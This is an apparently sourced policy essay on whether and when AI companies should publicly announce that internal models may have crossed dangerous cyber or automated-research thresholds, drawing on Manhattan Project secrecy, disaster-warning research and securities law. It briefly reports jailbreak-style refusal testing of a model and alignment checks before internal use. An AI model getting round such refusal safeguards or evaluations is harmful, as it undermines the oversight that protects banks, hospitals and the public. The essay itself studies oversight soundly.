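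The bombing of Hiroshima was far more than a notice, because it destroyed a city and changed what the United States could threaten to do. At Potsdam that July, President Truman told Stalin about the successful test. That was closer to a notice, but its effect is unclear. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books repeats a Russian historian's story that he overheard Stalin order the Soviet bomb project to speed up. The reviewer gave the story little weight because the historian's book contained many serious errors.

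The bomb also gives some idea of how much it helps rivals to know that something is possible, compared with knowing the details. According to Time, a group of Chicago scientists who had worked on the bomb said in 1945 that the "greatest secret" had been that one was possible at all. They expected other countries to need two to five years to build one, and the Soviet Union tested its first after four. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets could have built one without spying, so stolen information saved them two or three years. Most of that information was the kind that a threshold notice would leave out.

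Open scientific papers helped too. In 1939 the physicist Rudolf Peierls published a way to calculate a critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used his paper to estimate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms. His method was more useful to a bomb builder than many announcements of a weapon would have been.

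Silence can also reveal a secret. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Bostrom makes the general point that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may decide that the idea is valuable. An AI company that regularly published results from its internal models and suddenly stopped would give its rivals the same kind of clue.

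The physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, who ran the American wartime research office, favoured something close to a public notice. They thought the best way to avoid an arms race was to disclose the history of the atomic bomb's development without the manufacturing details. Holloway doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb earlier would have prevented the race, because Stalin was worried about the American monopoly and would still have wanted his own bomb.

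### Are rivals already racing as hard as they can?

The racing objection is that a notice could lead competitors to buy more chips, use more of them for automated research or shorten their safety tests. Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already going about as fast as they can and that China will find out anyway. In a footnote to his essay, he adds that a published safety case wouldn't help China go faster, and that Chinese spies would probably already know most of what a company revealed about its capabilities. He expects project leaders and the White House to exaggerate the downsides of disclosure.

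The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that even a determined rival can be pushed to work harder. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Truman's January 1950 decision to develop the weapon made the Soviet effort more urgent, as did the American tests of 1952 and 1954.

American ignorance of Soviet progress also fueled this race. The United States knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the first test in August 1953, and assumed that the Soviets were working as hard as they could. Americans who wanted the weapon had won the argument in 1950 by pointing out that the Soviet Union might be ahead. AI companies that can't see each other's internal models may reason in the same way. If notices were mandatory and companies trusted each other to comply, they could take some reassurance from a rival's silence. Voluntary notices can't provide that reassurance,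 because a company that says nothing may be hiding a model.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that his reply covers only foreign governments. American AI companies and developers who release their models' weights don't spy on each other as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. One commenter thought his proposals would speed these rivals up considerably by pointing them towards the right research, helping them attract very large investments, and letting them train their own models on the leader's outputs.

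That objection is strong against Kokotajlo's full package, which includes internal test scores and access to the models for thousands of researchers. It is weaker against a bare notice, which contains no outputs to copy and reveals little about which research worked. A rival could still show the notice to investors as proof that it needs more money to keep up.

Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening already, and that the public is the group without a credible source. If so, a notice would mainly inform the public. But cybersecurity shares fell the day after the leak about Mythos Preview in March 2026, which suggests that investors know less than the commenter claimed.

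Even if a notice helped competitors catch up, the effect on safety would depend on how the leading company uses its lead. It might spend the time on extra testing, in which case a smaller lead would make everyone less safe, or it might keep going at full speed. The effect also depends on which companies learn from which. One commenter suggested that it would be best for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones. A rule for every company would make it flow both ways, and if the companies that guard their secrets best are also the most careful, they would lose the most.

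Charnock and colleagues link the worry about racing to disclosures about computing power. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of its computing power to internal models, competitors may feel they have to accelerate their own automated research. They describe this reaction as plausible but have not observed it. They suggest publishing only a rough summary of the figure, or giving it to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence.

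The announcements of 2025 and 2026 don't provide a good test of whether a notice speeds up rivals. OpenAI's warning about Astra came four months after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI would probably have wanted a model that was good at security work anyway. To detect a reaction, outsiders would have to know whether rivals moved computing power or cut testing in the weeks after an announcement. OpenAI published figures on how its computing power shifted in August, but they show how it handled its own model rather than how it reacted to a rival's announcement.

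There is better evidence that companies were already under pressure. In February 2026, before either announcement, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, partly on the grounds that other developers would carry on. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that the race is happening regardless, but it doesn't show that the companies couldn't have gone faster.

### How much would leak?

The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together includes guesses about what share of progress in AI algorithms would leak to covert projects under three sets of rules.

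- With total research transparency, where nearly everything except the weights is public, about 67% would leak.
- If researchers worked inside a guarded site, and auditors could publish partly redacted reports about it, about 47% would leak.
- If researchers had to stay on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside, about 14% would leak.

The group calls these estimates very rough and says it has no expertise in security. The estimates also cover much wider disclosure than a threshold notice, including code, experiments and researchers' knowledge. A sentence announcing that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't contain an algorithm, so the 67% figure is not an estimate of the effect of telling the public.

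The 47% estimate is the most useful for judging a notice, because those rules allow public reports on what the models can do. Even under those rules, the group expects algorithms to leak mainly through researchers who enter and leave the site and remember what they saw. AI researchers today go home in the evening and sometimes take jobs with competitors, so a rival that wants to know how a model works has better sources than a public notice.

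However, the estimates cover only leaked algorithms. They would leave out a rival that learned nothing about the methods but doubled its spending because it now knew they worked.

### Telling only governments

The Manhattan Project's official history, quoted in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, gave two security reasons for keeping quiet. Less publicity would make it harder for the enemy to learn about the project and would preserve the element of surprise.

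The first reason applies to AI companies, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. Surprise could matter a great deal to a government that wanted to use a model against an adversary's computers, but it matters less to a company that plans to sell its model. A public warning would give the adversary time to repair its computers, but it would also give hospitals and banks time to repair theirs.

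A confidential report can also include what a public notice has to leave out, such as flaws that nobody has fixed yet and weaknesses in the company's security. Officials could then help protect the model before anyone else knew about it. This is a good reason to tell the government first, but a much weaker reason never to tell the public, because the risk of theft falls once the company has secured the model.

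*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) illustrates a drawback of secrecy from the public. By February 1945 the Manhattan Project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, far too many to hide, and members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told a House subcommittee how much the project had spent but declined to answer several other questions. When Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation, Patterson recommended showing him rough costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being."

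The War Department had also refused to let Harry Truman's Senate committee visit one of the sites. Truman became president that April, and the secretary of war then had to explain to him what the committee had not been allowed to see.

Elected representatives could therefore ask whether the housing was too expensive, but most could not ask whether the country should build the bomb. They also had no chance to question the physicists who worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects an AI project to face arguments with equally high stakes but fewer calculations and more speculation. He also expects the White House to consult few outside experts, because any of them might leak. A government that receives a confidential report may then have to rely on the company's own staff to explain how dangerous the model is.

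## Would people panic, or dismiss the notice as hype?

Officials sometimes keep bad news private because they expect the public to panic. Critics of AI companies predict instead that people will take the notice for advertising and ignore it. Both could be right if the first notice alarms people but they lose interest by the fifth.

### Who believes in panic?

Someone who says a notice would cause panic may mean that people would behave dangerously, that investors would sell their shares, or that politicians would pass rash laws. Most of the research is about dangerous behavior.

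Psychologists use "mass panic" to mean exaggerated fear that spreads through a crowd and makes people flee without thinking. Drury, Novelli and Stott call this a myth in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*. They point to more than 50 years of research in which people caught in emergencies usually behaved sensibly and often helped each other.

They also surveyed 448 people in Britain to find out who believes the myth. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, police officers' average agreement that crowds panic was 4.07, compared with 5.30 for the general public and 5.77 for football stewards. The police still agreed with several parts of the idea, such as that emotion overwhelms reason in a crowd.

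Every group opposed restricting information in an emergency, and the police opposed it most strongly. But the more firmly people believed in mass panic, the more willing they were to restrict it. That belief accounted for 19% of the variation in their answers about restricting information. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show what a police chief would do with frightening news.

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami suggests how harmful it can be to assume the public will panic. According to a January 2005 note on *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column about risk communication, officials and experts knew the tsunami might be coming and decided not to warn the public because they were afraid of causing panic. The column calls this kind of official alarm "panic panic".

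### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a closer comparison for an AI notice than a flood is, because the danger was invisible, experts disagreed about it, and a company had much of the information.

During the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. *The social psychology of public response to warnings of a nuclear power plant accident* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reports that more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to. ORAU, an American university consortium, puts the number who left at 144,000. Of those who left, 83% said confusing and conflicting information was one of their reasons.

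The plant's operator added to the confusion by describing the plant as "cooling according to design" while engineers worried about a hydrogen explosion, a writer in Power Magazine recalls. The operator's public relations director later explained that the statement was true because nuclear plants are designed to survive serious accidents. The writer argues that authorities make panic more likely when they are less than candid in order to prevent it.

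People who leave because they can't tell which expert to believe aren't panicking, as psychologists use the word. But far more people left than officials intended, so supporters of public notice shouldn't assume that people who are warned will do only what they're advised to do.

Mileti and Peek reviewed research on many kinds of hazard to find out what makes people respond well to warnings. A useful warning describes the danger, who is at risk, what to do, how much time is left, and who is giving the warning. Officials should also be definite about what they don't know. One of the examples combines a "cannot rule out" notice with an instruction. Officials say they can't know whether the reactor will explode, but tell everyone within two miles to leave in case it does.

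By that standard, OpenAI's August notice about Astra was incomplete, since it left out the timing and the systems most at risk.

### A warning with nothing to do

Most disaster research concerns local dangers that people can escape. Karl (2023), in *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies*, applies this research to news of an asteroid on course for Earth and concludes that the usual prediction of chaos is largely false. But the evidence comes from ordinary disasters because nobody has yet had to announce an asteroid impact, and predictions about AI notices have the same weakness.

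Most citizens could do little about a notice on automated AI research except worry or write to their representatives. The closest precedent is probably the colour-coded terrorism alert system that the United States introduced in 2002. It had five levels, from green to red, and no stated criteria for choosing between them.

Shapiro and Cohen reported in 2007 that the US government had never lowered its colour-coded terrorism alert below yellow, the middle level, and had raised it to orange eight times. None of those eight alerts ended with the disruption of a terrorist cell. The government advised businesses to take steps such as installing caller ID. In one survey, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more specific information about the threat. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons.

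In *The DHS is Getting Rid of the Color-Coded Terrorism Alert System*, the security writer Bruce Schneier said he thought the system was doomed because the alerts "don't tell people what they can do". He believed they only made people afraid. Shapiro and Cohen, however, describe widespread jokes and derision. A vague AI notice with no advice would probably cause a similar mixture of unease and mockery rather than mass panic, though that would still be a bad outcome.

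### Markets and rash laws

Studies of evacuations don't reveal much about financial markets. People leaving a burning building can help each other without much added risk to themselves, but in a bank run each depositor has a reason to withdraw money before the others do. A notice that a model could break into banks might therefore do damage even if every customer behaved rationally. Before the notice came out, officials would need a plan for reassuring depositors.

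Cybersecurity shares fell sharply after the Mythos leak, but that doesn't show that investors were irrational, because they had learned something that could affect those companies' profits. Keeping the model secret for longer might only have postponed the fall and given an advantage to people who already knew about it.

As for rash laws, Schneier called the colour-coded system a relic of the panic after the September 11 attacks, but Shapiro and Cohen concluded from interviews that officials had designed it fairly carefully. They found that the officials had assumed the public would trust the system and had included no way to win back lost trust. Careful legislators can also write bad rules, and they would probably be under more pressure if they first heard about a dangerous model after an attack.

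### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

If a company often announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability and nothing bad follows, people may stop paying attention. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect, because about three in four in the United States are false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves, yet they didn't seem to have noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, and a county's actual rate did not predict its residents' ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors. The researchers urge caution about their result, but earlier research they discuss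 also linked high false-alarm rates to 29% to 40% more deaths and injuries.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that the actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. They ran four online surveys with a total of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. False alarms may have been too common there for differences between counties to matter much. About 30% of participants lived in a county where every tornado warning over five years had been false.

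Laboratory experiments give a clearer answer because researchers can control how often the warnings are wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and a moderate cry-wolf effect. If this carries over to AI, a company would gain little credibility by staying silent about a few borderline models.

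Giving people a probability helped more. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game. In one version, players could either pay 75 tokens or risk losing 100. The chance of a loss averaged 50%, so without further information it was better to take the risk. But in some rounds the chance was above 75%, which made it better to pay.

| Information the students received | How often they paid when paying was the better choice |
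|---|---|
| Only the long-run average | 22% |
| A recommendation | 62% |
| The probability for that round | 88% |
| Both | 82% |

Students became less likely to follow a forecast as false alarms accumulated, and the effect was strongest when they received a recommendation without a probability. In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok explained how they had worked out the recommendations, but found little evidence that the explanation could replace the probability.

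### What does "cannot rule out" tell people?

"Cannot rule out" admits uncertainty without giving its size. Suppose a hospital could spend $50,000 on emergency measures that would prevent a break-in costing $1 million. It thinks that a model above the threshold would create a 10% chance of such a break-in, and a model below it would create none. If *q* is the chance that the model is above the threshold, the measures are worth buying when

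*q* × 0.10 × $1,000,000 > $50,000

which means when *q* is above 50%. A company might reasonably use the words "cannot rule out" at 10% or at 90%, so the hospital can't tell from them whether to spend the money. Even a rough range would help, although developers may find it hard to produce one that they can defend.

People can also see whether a tornado has arrived, but they can't see whether a model has met a threshold. They may decide that a notice was a false alarm because no disaster followed, even if the company's safeguards prevented one. If the company never follows up, readers have to guess whether the model met the threshold. OpenAI resolved some of this uncertainty about Astra by confirming its finding 25 days after the first notice.

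How people remember a mistaken warning may depend on whether they think there was a good reason for it. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, the largest group described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. But 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them mentioned lies. If a company's warning turns out to be wrong, people are more likely to see it as reasonable if the company published its reasons when it gave the warning.

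These studies involve tornadoes, icy roads and games played for small sums of money, and their warnings come far more often than notices about AI models would. They are good evidence that people handle stated uncertainty better than false certainty, but weaker evidence about how many mistaken AI notices the public would tolerate.

### Danger as an advertisement

A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power to customers and investors, as with Mythos Preview and Astra. A claim about automated research can do the same, because a model that could replace the company's researchers might replace a customer's staff too. Critics therefore suspect that such warnings are marketing.

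In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI was then a non-profit, though it created a profit-making arm the following month.

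In August, two researchers from Brown University said they had reproduced the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and when it released the full one in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, though OpenAI was fairly open about its uncertainty and described withholding the model as an experiment. The more serious problem was that OpenAI had set no threshold in advance, so nobody could later check whether GPT-2 had met one.

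### Was Mythos hype?

Anthropic met the same suspicion in April 2026. Schneier called its account of Mythos Preview a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who thought it "smells overhyped" and objected that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate.

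Some outsiders could test the model themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute did so, and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, reviews the public evidence. It separates two skills that Anthropic had announced together: discovery, which is finding a flaw in software, and exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack.

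The evidence for a jump in exploit development was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had judged the two models about equal based on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

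The gain in discovery was less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for much of the searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems better than earlier tools. Other users were more impressed, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers.

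Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". It thought the improvement in finding flaws probably came mostly from fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered, both of which save people time.

So Anthropic had a commercial motive and was also largely right. The sceptics had a point about discovery, which Anthropic could have addressed by comparing Mythos Preview with older models on the same budget. The review also came nine weeks after the announcement. Banks and hospitals had to decide how seriously to take the announcement in the first few days, when they had much less evidence.

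### Self-improvement and the self-graded intern

Claims about automated research are harder to check because most of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic published its account of AI building itself, which Clark co-wrote, on June 4, 2026. The company had filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public about a week earlier, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to stir up excitement before the sale.

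David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fears about safety to get rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation. Nolan also points out that the company called for a pause in AI development only if several leading developers in different countries agreed to stop too, which seemed unlikely.

The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show the warning was false. Anthropic's report included several caveats that made its figures less impressive, and METR's autumn study later found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to let METR check.

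OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" is easier to dismiss as hype because nobody outside the company could check the result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) complains that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

OpenAI published its agents' weaknesses alongside their successes, which counts against the charge that this is pure marketing. It now aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That leaves time to settle on a definition and choose an outside judge before the company has a result to promote.

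In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio raises a broader doubt about OpenAI's sincerity. OpenAI called for audits and incident reports in April 2026, but it had earlier opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required both. It may have objected to the details or to a state making the rules. Even so, supporting a specific law that would bind the company is better evidence of sincerity than publishing a general policy paper.

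### Making a notice believable

Readers can allow for a company's motives by asking how likely it would be to make the same announcement if the claim were false. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a company has a model above a threshold. They expect it to announce such a model 90% of the time, but also to make the same claim 30% of the time when it has no such model. After an announcement, the chance that the claim is true is

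(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If requiring an outside tester to confirm the result reduces false announcements from 30% to 5%, the chance that the notice is true rises to about 82%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why outside confirmation can make a notice more believable than stronger language from the company can.

Fixed thresholds help as well. If a company has to announce every crossing, it can't pick only the results that would please customers or wait for a convenient week. Some of its notices would then contain findings that hurt sales, which would give people more reason to believe the rest. This works only if the company can't quietly rewrite a threshold when a model approaches it.

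### What securities law requires

American securities law discourages companies from misleading investors about their models, but it doesn't create a general duty to reveal what an internal model can do.

The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in both private and listed companies. It prohibits false statements about material facts, and half-truths that mislead by leaving something out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter, so a company can't assume that a possible threshold crossing is immaterial just because it is uncertain.

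Investors who sue under this rule must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to excuse vague boasts, so it would be hard to sue a company for calling a model a "step change" and much easier to sue one for inventing a test score. In 2024, two investment firms paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

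The rule is weaker when a company says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that investors can't sue a company under the rule's ban on misleading statements merely for staying silent. They need to point to a statement that the missing fact made misleading.

A company going public has stricter duties. Its registration statement must describe the material risks of buying its shares. If the statement contains a material error or omits something the law requires, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The statement must be accurate when it takes effect, so the company may have to amend it if a model crosses a threshold after the first filing.

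Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Courts have let investors sue companies, including Alphabet and Facebook, for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. If Anthropic concluded before the filing took effect that it had met the threshold, it would have good reason to change that wording.

Preparing to sell shares to the public can also make a company more cautious about speaking. The law restricts publicity that could increase demand for shares before a sale, and a dramatic voluntary notice might look like such publicity, so lawyers could advise the company to wait. A legal duty to publish short, factual notices would make the conflict between informing the public and following these rules easier to manage.

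Once its shares are listed, a company must report certain events within four business days. These include a material cybersecurity incident but not a new capability in an internal model, which the company might not disclose until its next quarterly report, if at all. If executives give selected investors important private information about a model, they must also make it public. That rule doesn't apply to briefings for government officials.

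Investors' interests can also differ from the public's. Evidence that an internal model could help someone make a biological weapon might matter a great deal to the public but have little effect on the company's expected profits. In that case, securities law might not require the company to tell anyone.

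## When should a notice go out, what should it say, and who could check it?

A law requiring public notice would need a deadline that runs from some event. Legislators could choose the model's release, a fixed calendar date, the start of internal use, or the company's finding that the model may have crossed a threshold. For Astra, the choice could have moved the announcement by more than seven weeks.

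### Four ways to set the deadline

Release is the most convenient time to issue a notice, because developers already test their models and publish system cards then. In 2025, Anthropic proposed a rule that would require a company to publish a system card when it deployed a new model or added a substantial new capability to an old one.

But companies are usually in a hurry to launch. If a missing document can hold up the launch, employees will finish it on time even if that means doing it badly, and safety researchers will drop other work to help. The document also comes too late for anything that goes wrong during internal use, and the rule encourages people to think that a model is harmless until it goes on sale. The rule never applies to a model the company keeps for itself, and it might give the company one more reason not to release it.

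A fixed schedule avoids a rush before launch, because the company reports every quarter on the models it has and no launch has to wait for the report. The rule could cover any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the company's public ones and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, it could exclude models below some absolute level of capability. It could also let the company wait a few months before publishing, to give it time to decide what to disclose and to avoid revealing an upcoming product.

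Regular reporting suits rules that apply to a whole company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that periodic assessments of a company are much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release, at least for misalignment.

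However, a new model may be in use for weeks before the next report, so readers have to judge it by results for older models. That is tolerable while progress is slow and steady and the company's safeguards are stronger than its current models require, ideally strong enough for any model it might train in the next six months. If progress doubles in speed, that six-month margin lasts only three months, and a delay of a few months becomes hard to justify. METR's autumn estimate suggests that Anthropic is already near that point. At double the speed, a report every six weeks would cover about as much progress as a quarterly report used to.

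Under a rule based on internal use, the public would learn about a model before most of the internal risks begin. METR already wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before they let many employees use a model, and a notice could follow those tests. However, this moves the rush to an earlier stage instead of removing it. Companies also test many versions of a model during training, so it may be unclear which version triggers the requirement. They would also resist announcing every new model before they were ready to sell it.

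Legislators could limit this rule to models far ahead of the public ones, for example by more than a year's progress at the 2025 rate. That limit would be difficult to apply because a company could choose whichever measure made the gap look smaller. The lead of Anthropic's Model 2 looked small on a general index and much larger on a test of research ability.

The last option is to require a notice within a set time after the company finds that a model may have crossed a threshold. The deadline could be 72 hours, the time that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would allow for reporting safety incidents, according to the Institute for Progress. This rule would tell people what they most need to know, but it can't be the only trigger because company thresholds are so far apart that a model can become much more dangerous without reaching the next one. The automation of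 research may also have no identifiable crossing date.

A company could also delay the finding. OpenAI's tests of Astra ran for several days before the company reached its conclusion, and a less willing company could leave such results unread for a month. To prevent this, the law could start the notice period at the formal decision or when the company first restricts a model because of a test result, whichever comes first.

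### The Astra dates under each rule

OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It confirmed the finding on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

| When the notice would be due | Date | Compared with release |
|---|---|---|
| When internal use begins | Unknown, but by August 2 | At least 32 days before |
| The day OpenAI actually gave notice | August 7 | 27 days before |
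| 72 hours after the first finding | August 9 | 25 days before |
| 15 days after the first finding | August 21 | 13 days before |
| On confirmation | September 1 | 2 days before |
| At release | September 3 | Same day |
| 72 hours after confirmation | September 4 | 1 day after |
| 30 days after the first finding | September 5 | 2 days after |
| At the end of the quarter | September 30 | 27 days after |

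The quarterly report does badly here partly because of when the finding came. The wait for Astra is 55 days, but the average would be about 45 if a company were equally likely to make a finding on any day of the quarter. A cutoff date can make the report even more out of date. If OpenAI could leave out the last 30 days, as Anthropic's policy allows, it might report on September 30 only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, four weeks after it had confirmed them.

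Waiting for confirmation would have cut the public's warning from 27 days to two, but it would have provided better evidence. By September 1, OpenAI could describe working attacks that Astra had built and report on its safeguards. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Waiting would also have avoided a false alarm if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. But a bank could have used those 25 days to check its backups and install overdue security updates, which would have been worth doing anyway. And if the 72 hours ran from confirmation, a company could obey the law and still start selling the model before warning the public.

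The word "release" can mean limited or general access. On September 3, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised most paying customers access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A law that counted only general release would have allowed OpenAI to wait a little longer before giving notice. It would not have applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

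Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the first row of the table precisely. The company announced Astra's results in mathematics on August 2, so staff must have been using it by then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use, followed by wider use of Astra models as coding agents, but gives no dates for either. A notice at the start of internal use might have contained little about hacking, because the results that worried OpenAI came from tests in the days before August 7.

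A short deadline therefore works best for dangerous capabilities, and a regular reporting schedule works best for automated research, where the company has to measure a trend. The objection that deadlines lead to rushed work applies much less to a notice of a few sentences than to a full risk assessment. OpenAI wrote its first notice in less than a day and could have left the longer analysis for a quarterly report.

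### What the notice should contain

Six items would be enough for a first notice. OpenAI's post of August 7 covered about four of them.

| Item | What OpenAI published on August 7 | What would have made it more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Cybersecurity and autonomous programming | The broad types of system most at risk |
| Threshold | Critical, with the full definition | The version of the framework |
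| Confidence | "Cannot rule out", based on preliminary tests | A rough probability |
| Extent of internal use | Only that it was pausing some activities | How many people had access, and whether the model worked on training code or ran unattended |
| Safeguards | Monitoring already in place; isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights on the way | When the unfinished safeguards would be ready |
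| Next update | No date | A date, even if there might be nothing new to report |

Knowing how widely a company uses a model internally helps readers judge how much could go wrong before release. More could go wrong with a model that writes code across the whole company than with one that 20 testers use in a sealed environment. OpenAI eventually disclosed that Astra models had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them internally. Publishing this in August would have been reassuring and would not have helped an attacker much.

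Promising a date for the next update keeps a company from announcing a suspicion and then going quiet, and gives it a natural occasion to withdraw a warning. Corrections should stay visible so that readers who relied on the original can see what changed. In September, OpenAI used the Astra system card's public change log to disclose that it had misconfigured a health test and to correct the scores. OpenAI also added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

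The same six items work for automated research, with small changes. The "confidence" item would be a range, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate of progress, and the company would have to state what rate it was comparing with.

### What the company could hold back

The company could leave out working attacks, security details, test questions and training methods. It should have to state the domain, the threshold and how confident it is that the model crossed it, since people would learn almost nothing from a notice without this information.

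Delay is harder to regulate. A company that has just discovered a model is dangerous may need a few days to secure the weights before it draws attention to them. It could tell the government at once and ask permission to postpone the public notice. If the permission expired automatically, say after 14 days, officials would have to renew it to extend the delay, so the notice couldn't stay secret just because they forgot about it. For Astra, a full 14-day delay would still have left two weeks of warning before release.

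Someone other than the company should judge the redactions. In a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a developer would write its own framework, write the report on it, and decide what to withhold. The permitted reasons for withholding information include security and trade secrets, which she considers "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The blueprint's yearly audit would not help, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the report was complete.

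Khan recommends that the law specify which fields a report must contain, how often it is due and where the company files it. The company would also give a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy, and someone would have power to settle disputes about what the public may see. A threshold notice is short enough for a regulator to settle such disputes quickly.

An outside reviewer can serve a similar purpose without a law. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received the full report and an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own staff. In its 2026 report on four companies, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. This lets readers know whether the redactions matter, though they have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that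 supported its main claims, and that it did not mention every removal.

### Anonymous notice

In the 2024 proposal in TIME, a company could keep its name out of the news by letting a government institute, now CAISI, make the announcement. Kolt and Brass's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests anonymity, which in a voluntary scheme would protect companies from reputational damage and so make them more willing to report embarrassing findings.

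Some readers don't need the name. A hospital can speed up its security updates without knowing whose model has improved at hacking.

But Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so an anonymous warning could be easy to trace. OpenAI had published impressive results from an unreleased model five days before its notice, so most readers would have guessed the source of an anonymous warning on August 7. Journalists would also have asked every company whether the model was theirs. If four of the five truthfully denied it, everyone would know it belonged to the fifth. If none answered, investors and customers might punish the four companies that had found nothing.

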